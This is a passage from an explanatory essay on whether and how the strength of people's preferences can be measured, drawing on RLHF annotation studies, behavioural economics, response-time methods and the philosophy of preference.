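| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to establish it. If we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −7 to 37 percentage points, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. People also failed to repeat about a quarter of their strongest preferences after three days, though some may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response, since either would count as a change.

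The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on pairs labeled "much better". That makes sense for checking whether a model can predict clear preferences. But a stake-weighting system couldn't discard the other pairs, because it has to detect when someone cares only slightly.

A larger test used HelpSteer3, a public set of human feedback from the chip company Nvidia. Its annotators label their preferences from 1, for slightly better, to 3, for much better. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) set aside 7,165 annotator answers, one at a time, and tested whether the strength of the other annotators' preferences predicted which response the remaining annotator would prefer. The remaining annotator agreed with the others 96.35 per cent of the time when their labels averaged 1.5 or less, and always agreed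 when the average was higher.

Agreement was this high partly because Khorasani and colleagues counted only cases in which all the other annotators preferred the same response. The result still shows that the labels carry information, since they predict the answer of someone who had no part in choosing them. But they predict whether most people would find one response clearly better, while stake weighting depends on whether a particular person cares more than someone else. This test would not identify an annotator who writes "much better" out of habit.

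### What the labels leave open

Khorasani and colleagues say their results don't show that the steps between labels are equal. Their training method still uses margins of 1, 2 and 3 by default, as one version of Llama 2 did. Researchers choose these values, and the choice can change which response wins when annotators disagree. Suppose two annotators call response A "better" and a third calls response B "much better". If the labels are worth 2 and 3, A wins by 4 to 3. If "much better" is really worth 5, B wins by 5 to 4.

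A strong label may also mean only that the comparison was easy. The HelpSteer3 results would look the same if people cared more about the pairs with strong labels or if those pairs were just easier to judge. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in their model, even when the margins are known, these explanations can be told apart only if the same prompt has several comparisons that fit together in a particular way. Only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in their HelpSteer3 training data met that condition.

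In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) avoid assuming equal steps. They rank comparisons from strongest to weakest and train the reward model to give stronger preferences larger reward gaps, without specifying how much larger. They usually rank each annotator's answers separately, so it doesn't matter if one person works faster or uses strong labels more freely than another.

They tried this with three signs of strength in a set of human feedback called MultiPref, in which four annotators judged each pair of responses. They then measured the accuracy of the reward models on a separate benchmark:

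| Sign of strength | Change in accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 percentage points higher |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Response time | No useful signal |

The comparison is somewhat biased against stated strength, which was measured by one person's choice between two labels, whereas agreement combined four people's answers. Response times in MultiPref also included time annotators spent explaining their answers and rating other qualities. Quick choices may therefore still indicate strong preferences in simpler tasks, as they seemed to in some experiments with gambles.

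Agreement between annotators was the most useful sign for training a reward model, but it is a poor measure of how strongly people feel. All four annotators might prefer a response with one fewer typing error, although none of them cares much. They might split evenly over a response about abortion because they all care a great deal. If a system treated agreement as strength of feeling, it would give the least weight to the questions people disagree about most intensely.

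### Changing what annotators see

The way developers ask for feedback can also change which option people prefer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. Every move subtracts a point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50. After learning the rules, people compared short stretches of driving.

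There are at least two sensible ways to compare stretches of the vehicle's movement. One is to add up the points the vehicle earned during each stretch. The other is to measure how far its moves fell short of the best ones available, which is called regret. A vehicle that turns away from the goal to pick up a coin may earn more points while making worse decisions. Reward-learning programs assume that people use one method or the other, and they learn the wrong reward if people use a different one.

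Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards each method in three ways:

- **Showing the numbers.** Annotators saw either the points or the regret for each stretch. Their choices moved clearly towards whichever number was on the screen, although nobody had told them to use it. There were about 40 people in each group.
- **Training.** Ten people learned to calculate points, and ten learned to calculate regret. Both groups' choices moved clearly in the intended direction. When other people had the same training and then judged a different game, only the training in points still had an effect.
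- **Changing the question.** Some people saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw a question about immediate outcomes or good decision-making. With nine people in each group, the effects were small, and only the question about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant one.

In a later version with random events, a question designed to encourage one method significantly moved people towards another, so developers can't assume that rewording a question will have the effect they intend.

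Everyone in these experiments had learned the same scoring rules, so the changes in their choices did not come from wanting different things. This supports the view that people can have fixed values and still express them differently when the task changes. But these values were points in a game the researchers had explained minutes earlier, so the experiments can't show whether people have equally definite values about chatbot responses, for which nobody has given them a scoring rule.

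Training annotators is also a problem because it can make their answers more consistent by telling them what to prefer. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) say that companies already do something like this when they collect human feedback. The companies tell annotators in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out disagreements or reduce them to a single answer.

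D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that developers are in effect running surveys and moderating content at the same time, because annotators' answers determine what a model may say. Current methods fall short of established survey standards. Among other things, developers need to be clearer about which population the annotators represent and whether the questions measure what they are supposed to. High agreement among annotators may only mean that they read the same instructions.

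Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared six interfaces for collecting people's opinions. The 360 participants each used one interface to judge text summaries and adjustments to the colours of images. Some rated one option at a time, some compared two, and others rated or ranked several. Ou and colleagues recommend showing several options together and letting people rank them and vary the distance between ranks.

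This would collect more information about strength than a plain ranking, but each person would still judge the distances on their own scale. The distances might also change if another option were added, just as people valued the music dictionaries differently when they saw both. All six interfaces had an "I don't know" button, which seems useful whichever interface developers choose, because without it a person with no preference has to make one up.

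### What people say matters and what they reward

Chen and colleagues used the PRISM dataset to compare two ways of finding out what people care about. Before talking to any models, 1,396 participants rated the importance of several qualities in AI responses, such as being factual, creative or safe, from 0 to 100. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. If the importance ratings measure how much people care about each quality, someone who rated being factual as highly important should raise their rating of a response more for being factual than someone who didn't.

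Chen and colleagues found that people who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other participants saw as strong on it, but did not favour responses that scored higher on text features meant to measure the same quality. Features the survey had not asked about, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely related to ratings as the features meant to measure the surveyed qualities.

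People may still know what they want. A simple measure of the text may be a bad guide to whether readers find it factual, and the problem would then be with the measure. The importance ratings were also bunched near the top of the scale, like the ratings of equal pay, averaging 90 for helpful responses, 89 for factual ones and 87 for fluent ones.

Specific requests were more informative than general importance ratings, which did not predict how much weight participants gave to length when rating responses. Participants whose written comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Those who asked for longer answers gave it more weight.

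People differed in stable ways, especially over response length, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate those differences well. Using personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what participants liked in general. So a system may need many more answers than people normally give to learn how strong an individual's preferences are, even when those preferences are lasting.

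This is a reason for the household system to ask Ana and Ben about particular arrangements. If Ana says that quiet matters a great deal to her, she may still accept an hour of drumming on Saturday afternoons. A request for no drumming after eight o'clock is better evidence of what she will accept, but it doesn't show how much she would mind if Ben ignored it.

### Language models that reverse their preferences

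Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators. This practice would be more helpful if the models gave consistent answers. A 2026 experiment tested four models (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5) on the kind of gambles that produce preference reversals in people. Each model chose between a P-bet and a $-bet and, in separate sessions, set a selling price for each. The experiment used 28 pairs of gambles, repeated every question ten times, and ran each model at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 queries.

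Because the models had no memory of their other answers, the analysis compared the overall pattern of choices with the overall pattern of prices. Let *p* be the share of choices that favour the P-bet, and let *q* be the probability that the model prices the P-bet higher. If we pick a choice and a pair of prices at random, the probability that they disagree is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.

The first part of the sum is the rate of the usual reversal, and the second is the rate of the opposite one. For example, if a model chooses the P-bet 80 per cent of the time but prices it higher only 35 per cent of the time, the two parts are 0.52 and 0.07, which add up to 0.59. However we match the choices with the prices, they must conflict at least 45 per cent of the time, which is the difference between *p* and *q*.

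| Result with the main wording | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P-bet, priced the $-bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the $-bet, priced the P-bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Least disagreement possible | 34.2% | 27.1% |

*Percentages are averages across the four models.*

The imbalance resembles the one in people, though less extreme than in the first experiment of 1971. The models rarely gave conflicting answers when one gamble was better in every respect, so they were not simply bad at comparing gambles. All four were more consistent at the highest reasoning setting, but substantial inconsistency remained, most of it too systematic to be random noise.

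The experiment does not show why this happens. The models may give more weight to prizes when a question asks for a price, as people seem to. They may also have learned the pattern from the many published descriptions of these experiments. The companies have since released newer models, which may give different results.

A model that stands in for people can also be inconsistent in ways that they are not. In the study of personal information in responses, a language model given the same responses and information as the participants picked the response they strongly preferred only 59.6 per cent of the time. It was much more likely than the participants to choose responses that used the personal information. So if the household system asked another model to judge from Ana's and Ben's messages who cared more, it might get one answer by asking for a comparison and another by asking for two prices.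 Asking people for their own prices would be a poor check, since the model and the people could have the same bias.

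## What behaviour can and cannot identify

An AI system could watch someone make far more choices than any experimenter has recorded. Several formal results concern what it could learn from a record of any length. Choices alone do not determine how much a person cares, so the system would also have to assume something about how people decide.

### The scale problem

The formula that developers use to train reward models is a standard model of noisy choice. With the noise written out, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

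1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*(A) − *u*(B)) / *s*)),

where *u*(A) and *u*(B) are the utilities of the options and *s* is the amount of noise in the person's choices. The formula divides the utility gap by *s*, so choices show how large the gap is relative to the noise, but not how large it is.

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between the two uses of the room many times, and that we can put their utilities on a common scale:

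| Person | Utility gap | Noise | Gap divided by noise | How often they choose the use they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 1 | 73% |

Ben cares twice as much as Ana, but his noisier choices make him appear to care less. A system given only the last column will favour Ana. Observing more choices would make the percentages more precise but would not separate the gap from the noise, since a gap of 20 with noise of 10 would also produce Ana's 88 per cent.

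The example assumes that the two scales are comparable, so the scale problem remains even after someone has found a common unit.

The strengths of one person's preferences are easier to compare, provided the noise stays the same from choice to choice. If Ana chooses the study over a storeroom 95 per cent of the time, the difference in how much she values them is about three times the noise. She therefore prefers the study to a storeroom about one and a half times as strongly as she prefers it to a music room. But if storerooms are easier than music rooms to compare with studies, the noise may be smaller when she chooses between a study and a storeroom, and the calculation fails.

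The same problem has complicated research on gambles. Many people choose a sure 16 Swiss francs over an 80 per cent chance of 21 francs, but choose a 20 per cent chance of 21 francs over a 25 per cent chance of 16. Dividing both probabilities by four should not change the choice of anyone who follows expected utility theory, but it cuts the utility gap between the options to a quarter. If the gap was twice the noise at first, a person would take the sure 16 francs 88 per cent of the time, but the 25 per cent chance of 16 only 62 per cent of the time. Noise could therefore make people seem to change their preferences when they have not, as Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues acknowledge in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*.

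### Many preferences for one pattern of behaviour

The standard model assumes that people usually choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a program could infer without that assumption. They model a person as a reward function, which rates each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They also suppose the program already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation could not help.

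If Ana takes the study whenever she can, at least three explanations fit:

| What Ana wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| The study | She picks what she wants |
| The music room | She picks the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She takes the study regardless |

Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some possible planner ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour anyway. Behaviour doesn't identify the strength of a preference either. If Ana says the study is worth $80 to her, she may be reporting accurately, or it may be worth $160 to her and she may halve every price she names. Likewise, when people in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment priced a $-bet far above the value their choices implied, their prices may have overstated its value or their choices may have understated it.

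Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any explanation that fits also generates the behaviour, since we only have to run the planner on the reward function. So no explanation can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself.
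2. A few extra lines of code turn that description into a trivial explanation, such as "she wants nothing and does this" or "she wants to do exactly what she does". These explanations are therefore about as simple as any can be.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. So if a program finds the correct explanation, there is another of about the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite.

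Getting the sign of the reward function wrong is the most worrying error, because the system would then work against the person it was meant to help. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a system with no assumptions about human rationality does, the person could have a reward function for which the loss is at least half the worst possible.

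They argue, but do not prove, that an explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than the trivial ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias, such as how far a social security number moves the price of chocolates. People also disagree about which decisions are irrational, so behaviour alone can't supply a standard of rationality. The step with the minus signs doesn't depend on this argument, but it does require a programming language that can express such operations briefly. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation was the shortest, but only if they already knew that explanation.

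One of their examples is a poker game. Alice has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. She matches his bet. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. Nothing she does in this hand shows which explanation is right, although someone who could follow her reasoning might be able to tell.

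### What modest assumptions cost

Few people would seriously suspect that Ana hates the study. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and call their result "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and often reach the same conclusions, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. A few of these assumptions might be enough for a program to infer preferences too. For example, assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones rules out the possibility that Ana picks the opposite of what she wants. Owain Evans and colleagues have modelled particular biases, such as giving too little weight to the future, and inferred people's preferences and biases together.

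Behaviour can't show whether an assumption about how people make mistakes is true. If someone buys cigarettes every day, a program that assumes only random errors will conclude that the person wants to smoke, while one that allows for short-sightedness may conclude that the person wants to quit. Both programs can predict tomorrow's purchase. Asking the smoker which choices were mistakes would help, but people's judgments of their own values vary with the order of the questions. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side.

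A wrong assumption can also make a system confident in a wrong answer. If pricing always inflates Ana's answers but the system treats her errors as random, each new price will increase its confidence in the inflated figure. Even an assumption that identifies the order of someone's preferences may not identify their strength. The standard model rules out the possibility that Ana wants the music room, but it can't distinguish a gap of 2 from a gap of 20.

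### Recovering preferences from response times

Data on response times can replace some assumptions about noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show in *Time Will Tell* that the time people take to choose can reveal which option they prefer, whatever the shape of the noise.

The shape matters because the option someone chooses more often need not have the higher average utility. An earlier version of *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) gives an example in which a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one in twenty chance of 20. The sure payment always has a utility of 1, but the utility of the gamble varies from about 0.17 to 3.31 because the person's attitude to risk changes from moment to moment. The person takes the gamble only 40 per cent of the time. Yet its average utility is 1.05, because its utility can be about 2.31 above that of the sure payment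 but is never more than about 0.83 below it.

Response times help because close choices tend to be slow. If someone picks an option only occasionally and slowly, they probably never prefer it by much. The test is to count the choices made within each possible time limit. If A is ahead of B at every limit, then A has the higher average utility. In symbols, the condition is

*p*(A) × *F*(A, *t*) ≥ *p*(B) × *F*(B, *t*) for every time *t*,

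where *p* is the share of choices that go to an option and *F* is the fraction of those choices made within time *t*. Suppose Ana chooses 100 times between the study and the music room, with one of two possible results for the music room:

| Time limit | Study | Music room, mostly slow choices | Music room, many fast choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 seconds | 30 | 15 | 30 |
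| 4 seconds | 50 | 30 | 35 |
| None | 60 | 40 | 40 |

If most of her choices of the music room are slow, she chooses the study more often within every time limit, and we can conclude that she prefers the study. If many are fast, she chooses the music room more often within one second. She might want the music room very much on those occasions, so we can't tell from this test which room she prefers.

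The result requires that a larger gap always means a faster choice, and that the relation between gap and time is the same for both options. It also requires the same person to face the same choice many times. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) report that slightly more than 60 per cent of the choices in an existing dataset passed the test. In the study of gambles with scaled-down probabilities, 115 students faced 18 pairs of lotteries 11 times each, and the test revealed a preference in almost 90 per cent of cases. It also showed that many students' preferences changed when the probabilities shrank, so noise can't explain all of the changes in their choices. However, eleven choices per pair give only a rough picture of how a student's response times vary.

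### Response times as a measure of strength

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also show which of two preferences is stronger. Suppose Ana's momentary preference for the study over the music room varies symmetrically around an average of *m*, and she chooses the study with probability *p*. Her preference falls below zero, and she picks the music room, with probability 1 − *p*. By symmetry, it rises above 2*m* equally often. Those occasions produce her fastest choices of the study and make up a fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* of all the times she chooses it. The slowest of these fast choices therefore shows how long she takes when her preference is exactly 2*m*. The longer that time, the smaller her average preference.

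This can solve the scale problem for Ana and Ben if we assume that both take 8/*v* seconds to choose when the gap is *v*. For Ana, who chooses the study 88 per cent of the time, the relevant choices are the fastest 14 per cent, and the slowest of these takes 8/4 = 2 seconds. For Ben, the relevant choices are the fastest 37 per cent, and the slowest takes 8/8 = 1 second. Ben now correctly appears to care more, despite his noisier choices.

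But if Ben took four times as long as Ana over everything, his time would be 4 seconds, and he would again appear to care less. Benkert and colleagues suggest dividing each person's response time by the time they take to answer a simple question, such as one about their background. That would correct for slow reading, but it wouldn't show that equal adjusted times mean equal strengths of preference. The comparison has to assume this to have a common unit.

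That assumption may not hold. People might deliberate longer over a choice because it matters to them, and Ana could answer quickly on purpose if she knew the system was timing her. An earlier task can also affect response times, since people who had priced gambles took longer over the same choices than people who had ranked them. In the feedback data Kaufmann and colleagues studied, response times gave no useful signal.

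Benkert and colleagues show more generally that stronger conclusions require knowing more about how the gap affects speed. Researchers can find out which of two groups has the higher median preference by assuming only that the gap affects speed in the same way in both. They can compare the groups' averages only if they know the exact form of this relation, apart from the unit, or also assume that preferences in each group are distributed symmetrically.

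Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, developed a related test that ranks groups by average strength of preference when each person answers only once. They assume that people's utilities are comparable and that the same gap between options takes the same time to decide in both groups. The method worked on questions with known answers, such as which of two lines is longer. They then asked a representative UK sample about issues such as inequality and gender discrimination. For almost 40 per cent of the questions, the method contradicted significant results based on the answers alone. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suspect that some people gave the respectable answer. That is plausible, but these questions had no known answers to check either measure against. The test also compares only groups, so it couldn't show whether Ana or Ben cared more from one answer each.

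### Choices made without effort

Ben's choices might be noisy because he isn't paying attention. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, estimated the effect of inattention from the choices of 1,224 Canadian high-school students. Each student made 55 choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, 30 in a simple format and 25 in a more complex one. In the model, a student makes enough effort to choose the lottery they prefer with probability *E*, and otherwise picks at random. The probability of choosing the riskier lottery is then

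*E* × (probability of preferring it) + (1 − *E*) × ½.

Belzil and Jagelka could separate inattention from wavering preferences because the two produce different errors. An inattentive student makes mistakes even when one lottery is obviously better, while a student with wavering preferences mostly changes their answer when the lotteries are close in value.

Random picks can bias an estimate of someone's preferences. Suppose a student prefers the riskier lottery in nine of ten choices but makes enough effort only 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random. The student will choose the riskier lottery 7.4 times on average (0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5) and look more cautious than they are. A student who prefers it in only one of the ten will choose it 2.6 times on average and look bolder than they are. Repeating the questions doesn't remove this bias, and Belzil and Jagelka point out that the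 correction for noise developed by Gillen and his colleagues doesn't either.

The table shows the median student's estimated dislike of risk, where 0 means no dislike:

| Format | Ignoring effort | Allowing for effort |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Complex | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The median student nearly always made enough effort in the simple format, but did so only about 60 per cent of the time in the complex one. Allowing for effort brought the two estimates much closer together, and the median student's attitude to risk then hardly varied from choice to choice. This supports the view that people have stable preferences that a difficult task can hide. But the model assumes that each student has a true preference. Students also chose between lotteries in both formats, so the results don't show that allowing for effort would bring people's choices into line with the prices they give.

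The estimates were also only modest predictors of students' choices from a set of six lotteries. They explained 10 to 13 per cent of the variation in the risk attitudes those choices implied, and 17 to 27 per cent after a correction for effort. Some of that improvement may be automatic, because the correction uses the same estimates.

Inattention could explain Ben's 73 per cent even if he always prefers the music room. He would choose it that often if he paid attention only 46 per cent of the time and chose at random otherwise. His inattention might still be a sign that he doesn't care much, since the students made more effort when they had more to gain by choosing well. A system that fully corrected for inattention could therefore remove some of the difference it was meant to measure.

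### Values that every method supports

All these methods need a theory of how people make errors. In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed an approach that relies less on one. They count a person as better off with A than with B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, under any admissible way of presenting the choice. Where choices conflict, they leave the options unranked, so the resulting ranking may be only a partial order.

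Applied to money, the same approach gives a range from the lowest to the highest value that an admissible method supports. If choosing and pricing were both admissible, the average values in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment would give a range of £6.55 to £18.32 for the $-bet and £8.18 to £8.87 for the P-bet. The P-bet's range lies inside the $-bet's, so neither bet ranks higher.

To use ranges for stake weighting, we also have to assume that a dollar means the same to everyone. Suppose three neighbours want the only parking space, and an AI system asks each for a price in several ways. Gita's answers range from $10 to $40, Hugo's from $30 to $50, and Iris's from $60 to $80.

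| Comparison | Smallest difference | Largest difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris minus Gita | $20 | $70 | Iris cares more |
| Iris minus Hugo | $10 | $50 | Iris cares more |
| Hugo minus Gita | −$10 | $40 | None |

Iris gets the space because even her lowest price is above everyone else's highest. If she moves away, the neighbours can't use the price ranges to choose between Gita and Hugo, so they will need another rule, such as taking turns.

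The ranges are more useful for ranking stakes than for weighing them. Iris's stake could be anything from 1.5 to 8 times Gita's. If Gita and Hugo both wanted to replace the parking space with a bicycle rack, their combined stake would be between $40 and $90 and Iris's between $60 and $80, so the system couldn't determine which side cared more.

Ranges can also hide agreement between methods. Suppose one method gives $10 for Gita and $30 for Hugo, and another gives $40 for Gita and $50 for Hugo. Their ranges overlap, but Hugo's price is higher under both methods, so the difference between them is informative even though the price levels are not. Comparing people one method at a time would preserve that information, but it works only if each method distorts both people's answers in much the same way. This is doubtful if they have seen different anchors or one of them is more used to paying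 for parking.

### Who decides which methods count

Adding a method can widen a range but never narrow it, so a long list of admissible methods may leave almost everyone unranked. In the embedding study of oil spills off Alaska, for example, the range would run from 29 cents to $85, which is too wide to be much use. A short list allows more conclusions, but they depend more on who chose the methods. If the system dropped the method that gave Hugo's $30 and his other answers were all between $45 and $50, he would clearly rank as caring more than Gita.

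Some exclusions are easy to defend. Bernheim and Rangel allow for setting aside choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, as when Ana prices the room from a plan with the wrong measurements. Excluding an answer is harder to defend when choosing and pricing conflict, because people can understand both questions and still answer inconsistently. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here too, since the answers alone don't show which method is at fault.

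Response times might sometimes identify what people prefer when their choices depend on how the options are presented. Benkert and colleagues consider two presentations that push people in opposite directions, such as two different defaults. They assume that both push an indifferent person equally hard, and that such a person decides equally fast under either. Under these assumptions, response times identify the share of people who really prefer each option. They tested this on an existing experiment that also included a neutral presentation, and their prediction was very close to what people chose there. But there is no agreed neutral task that could provide the same check for choosing and pricing.

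Otherwise, someone has to judge which methods to admit. The NOAA panel did this for environmental surveys when it recommended questions framed as votes. A household could leave the decision to the developer of its AI system, but that would give the developer a large influence over whose wishes prevail. Ana and Ben could each choose their own method, but Ellis and Huang found that many people choose the less accurate one, and both would have a reason to pick whichever method made their own stake look larger. It might be better for them to agree on a list of methods before either answers. Even then, if Ben has more money than Ana, he can predict that methods based on prices will favour him.

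## Whether there is a fact about how much someone cares

Ana and Ben could agree on a list of methods without agreeing on what the methods measure. If Ana says she would pay $80 for the study, there are at least four views of what that figure is. They differ over what a more careful system could find out:

| View | What Ana's $80 is | What better questions could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Definite strength | A measurement of how much she cares, with some error | The correct figure |
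| Range | One of many figures that fit how much she cares | Roughly where the range begins and ends |
| Dispositions | What she says when someone asks for a price | What she would say to other questions |
| Basic values | A conclusion she has drawn from what matters to her | The values and reasons behind the price |

### Four views of a stated strength

In *Knowing What You Want*, a 1980 chapter, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein described it as an "article of faith" in their field that people had reasonably well-defined opinions about how desirable things were. Researchers assumed that careful questioning would reveal these opinions.

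Later defenders of this view accept that questions distort answers, but think researchers can correct the distortions. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a proposal by the economist Han Bleichrodt and his colleagues, who attribute inconsistent answers to "deficiencies in our measurement instruments". They imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, guided only by the patient's inconsistent survey answers. The doctor would estimate how far the answers misweight probabilities and exaggerate losses, then remove both effects. The best argument for this view is that many distortions are regular enough to model. Modelling them sometimes reconciles conflicting answers, as it did when Belzil and Jagelka allowed for students' effort.

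The case for a range begins with choices that people can't settle. Suppose Ana can't decide between the study and a larger bedroom. If she valued them equally, adding $5 to either should make her prefer that one. If she still can't decide, she apparently neither prefers one nor values them equally. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, gives a reason to expect such cases: people have many goals that no common measure covers, so it may be impossible in principle to rank all their options.

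Ana's indecision doesn't prove that her preference is a range, because she might have an exact preference that she doesn't know about. A range with sharp ends also replaces one definite number with two, and different methods can give different values for both. And a range doesn't by itself explain why pricing pushes so many people in the same direction.

*‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, supports the view that there are only dispositions. To explain why shoppers buy whatever a shop displays most prominently, we need to know how the display directs their attention and how attention affects the weight they give each feature. Calling one distribution of attention correct and the others mistaken adds nothing to the explanation. The political scientist John Zaller similarly argued that people hold many considerations about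 a political issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind.

Dispositions can be stable, which fits the finding that people price gambles consistently even when their prices conflict with their choices. They also allow for rough facts about how much someone cares, such as that Ana would mind losing her sight more than losing the study, however anyone asked her. But this view has trouble explaining why Ana's answer would be wrong if she typed $80 when she meant $800. A defender could reply that she is disposed to correct it, but then some dispositions count for more than others, and we need to know which.

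Fischhoff set out the idea of basic values in a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* At one extreme, people have an answer ready for any question about what they want, and at the other, they have only a few basic values and must work out everything else. People are more likely to have ready answers when a topic is familiar, matters to them, has few consequences and comes up in a form they are used to. Ana knows the house and what she would do with a study, but she may never have put a price on a room.

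Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) write in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that "people cannot know what they want in all possible situations." This would explain why someone can be steadfast about fairness but easily swayed about the price of a keyboard. It doesn't settle whether there is a fact about how strong a specific preference is. Someone who has never multiplied 347 by 29 can still get the answer wrong, because the numbers determine it. If Ana's basic values similarly determined a price, she would have a definite strength of preference that she had not yet worked out. If they don't fully determine one, they rule out some prices but leave several that she could reasonably name.

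### Why disagreement between methods is not enough

Disagreement between methods doesn't show that there is nothing to measure, just as disagreement between early thermometers didn't show that temperature was unreal. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes thermometers filled with different liquids but given the same marks for freezing and boiling water, with 100 equal degrees in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44. Both show the same one of two baths as warmer, but they give different figures for the difference. A water thermometer can even get the order wrong, because water contracts as it warms from 0°C to 4°C.

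Scientists made progress in measuring temperature before they had a complete theory of it. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers containing different amounts of air agreed well, so he trusted air thermometers more. Thermodynamics later defined temperature without reference to any particular substance, and physicists could then work out each instrument's error.

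Regnault's test doesn't identify the better way to measure preferences. People's choices are fairly consistent with their other choices, and the prices they give are fairly consistent with their other prices of the same kind. Each method therefore passes the test, even though the methods give conflicting results.

We can use rational choice theory mainly to detect when answers conflict, which limits its ability to play the part of thermodynamics. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in which some students received a mug and could sell it, while others chose between a mug and money. Both groups could leave with the same things, yet the median value was $7.12 for sellers and $3.12 for choosers. Rational choice theory rules out this difference, but we can't use it to determine whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

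The statistician Leonard Savage had this problem with his own answers to two questions from the economist Maurice Allais:

| Situation | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| 2 | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2.5 million |

Savage preferred the safer option in Situation 1 and the riskier one in Situation 2. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because the situations differ only in a result that has an 89 per cent chance of occurring whichever option he chooses. That result is $500,000 in Situation 1 and nothing in Situation 2.

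To resolve the conflict, Savage ignored the shared 89 per cent and asked whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He would not, so he switched to the safer option in Situation 2 and felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues point out that he had added a question and decided to trust his answer to it. Someone else could reflect just as carefully and change their choice in Situation 1 instead. Reflection made Savage consistent, but that doesn't show he had held the final preference all along.

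Some choices can be judged against an independent standard. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy the same electricity on a needlessly expensive tariff are making a mistake, since we can safely assume they would rather pay less. The research on phone plans could count errors for the same reason. But there is no such standard for how much Ana should care about having a study.

People's judgments of their own happiness also depend on what they are attending to, which makes later happiness a doubtful standard. Psychological theories of error do better at predicting which way a method will push an answer. Shubatt and Yang's model does this well, but it assumes that people have a stable preference, which errors then distort.

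Neither the disagreement between methods nor the comparison with temperature settles whether there is a fact about how much someone cares. The evidence against such a fact would be stronger if people kept giving conflicting answers after understanding both questions and thinking about the conflict. The two men in the 1971 experiment who refused to change their answers are a small example, although people can also be stubborn about a mistake.

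### The inner rational agent

Many economists want to respect people's own judgments even when their choices conflict. One approach, which Hausman calls preference purification, is to work out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no psychological evidence for such an agent.

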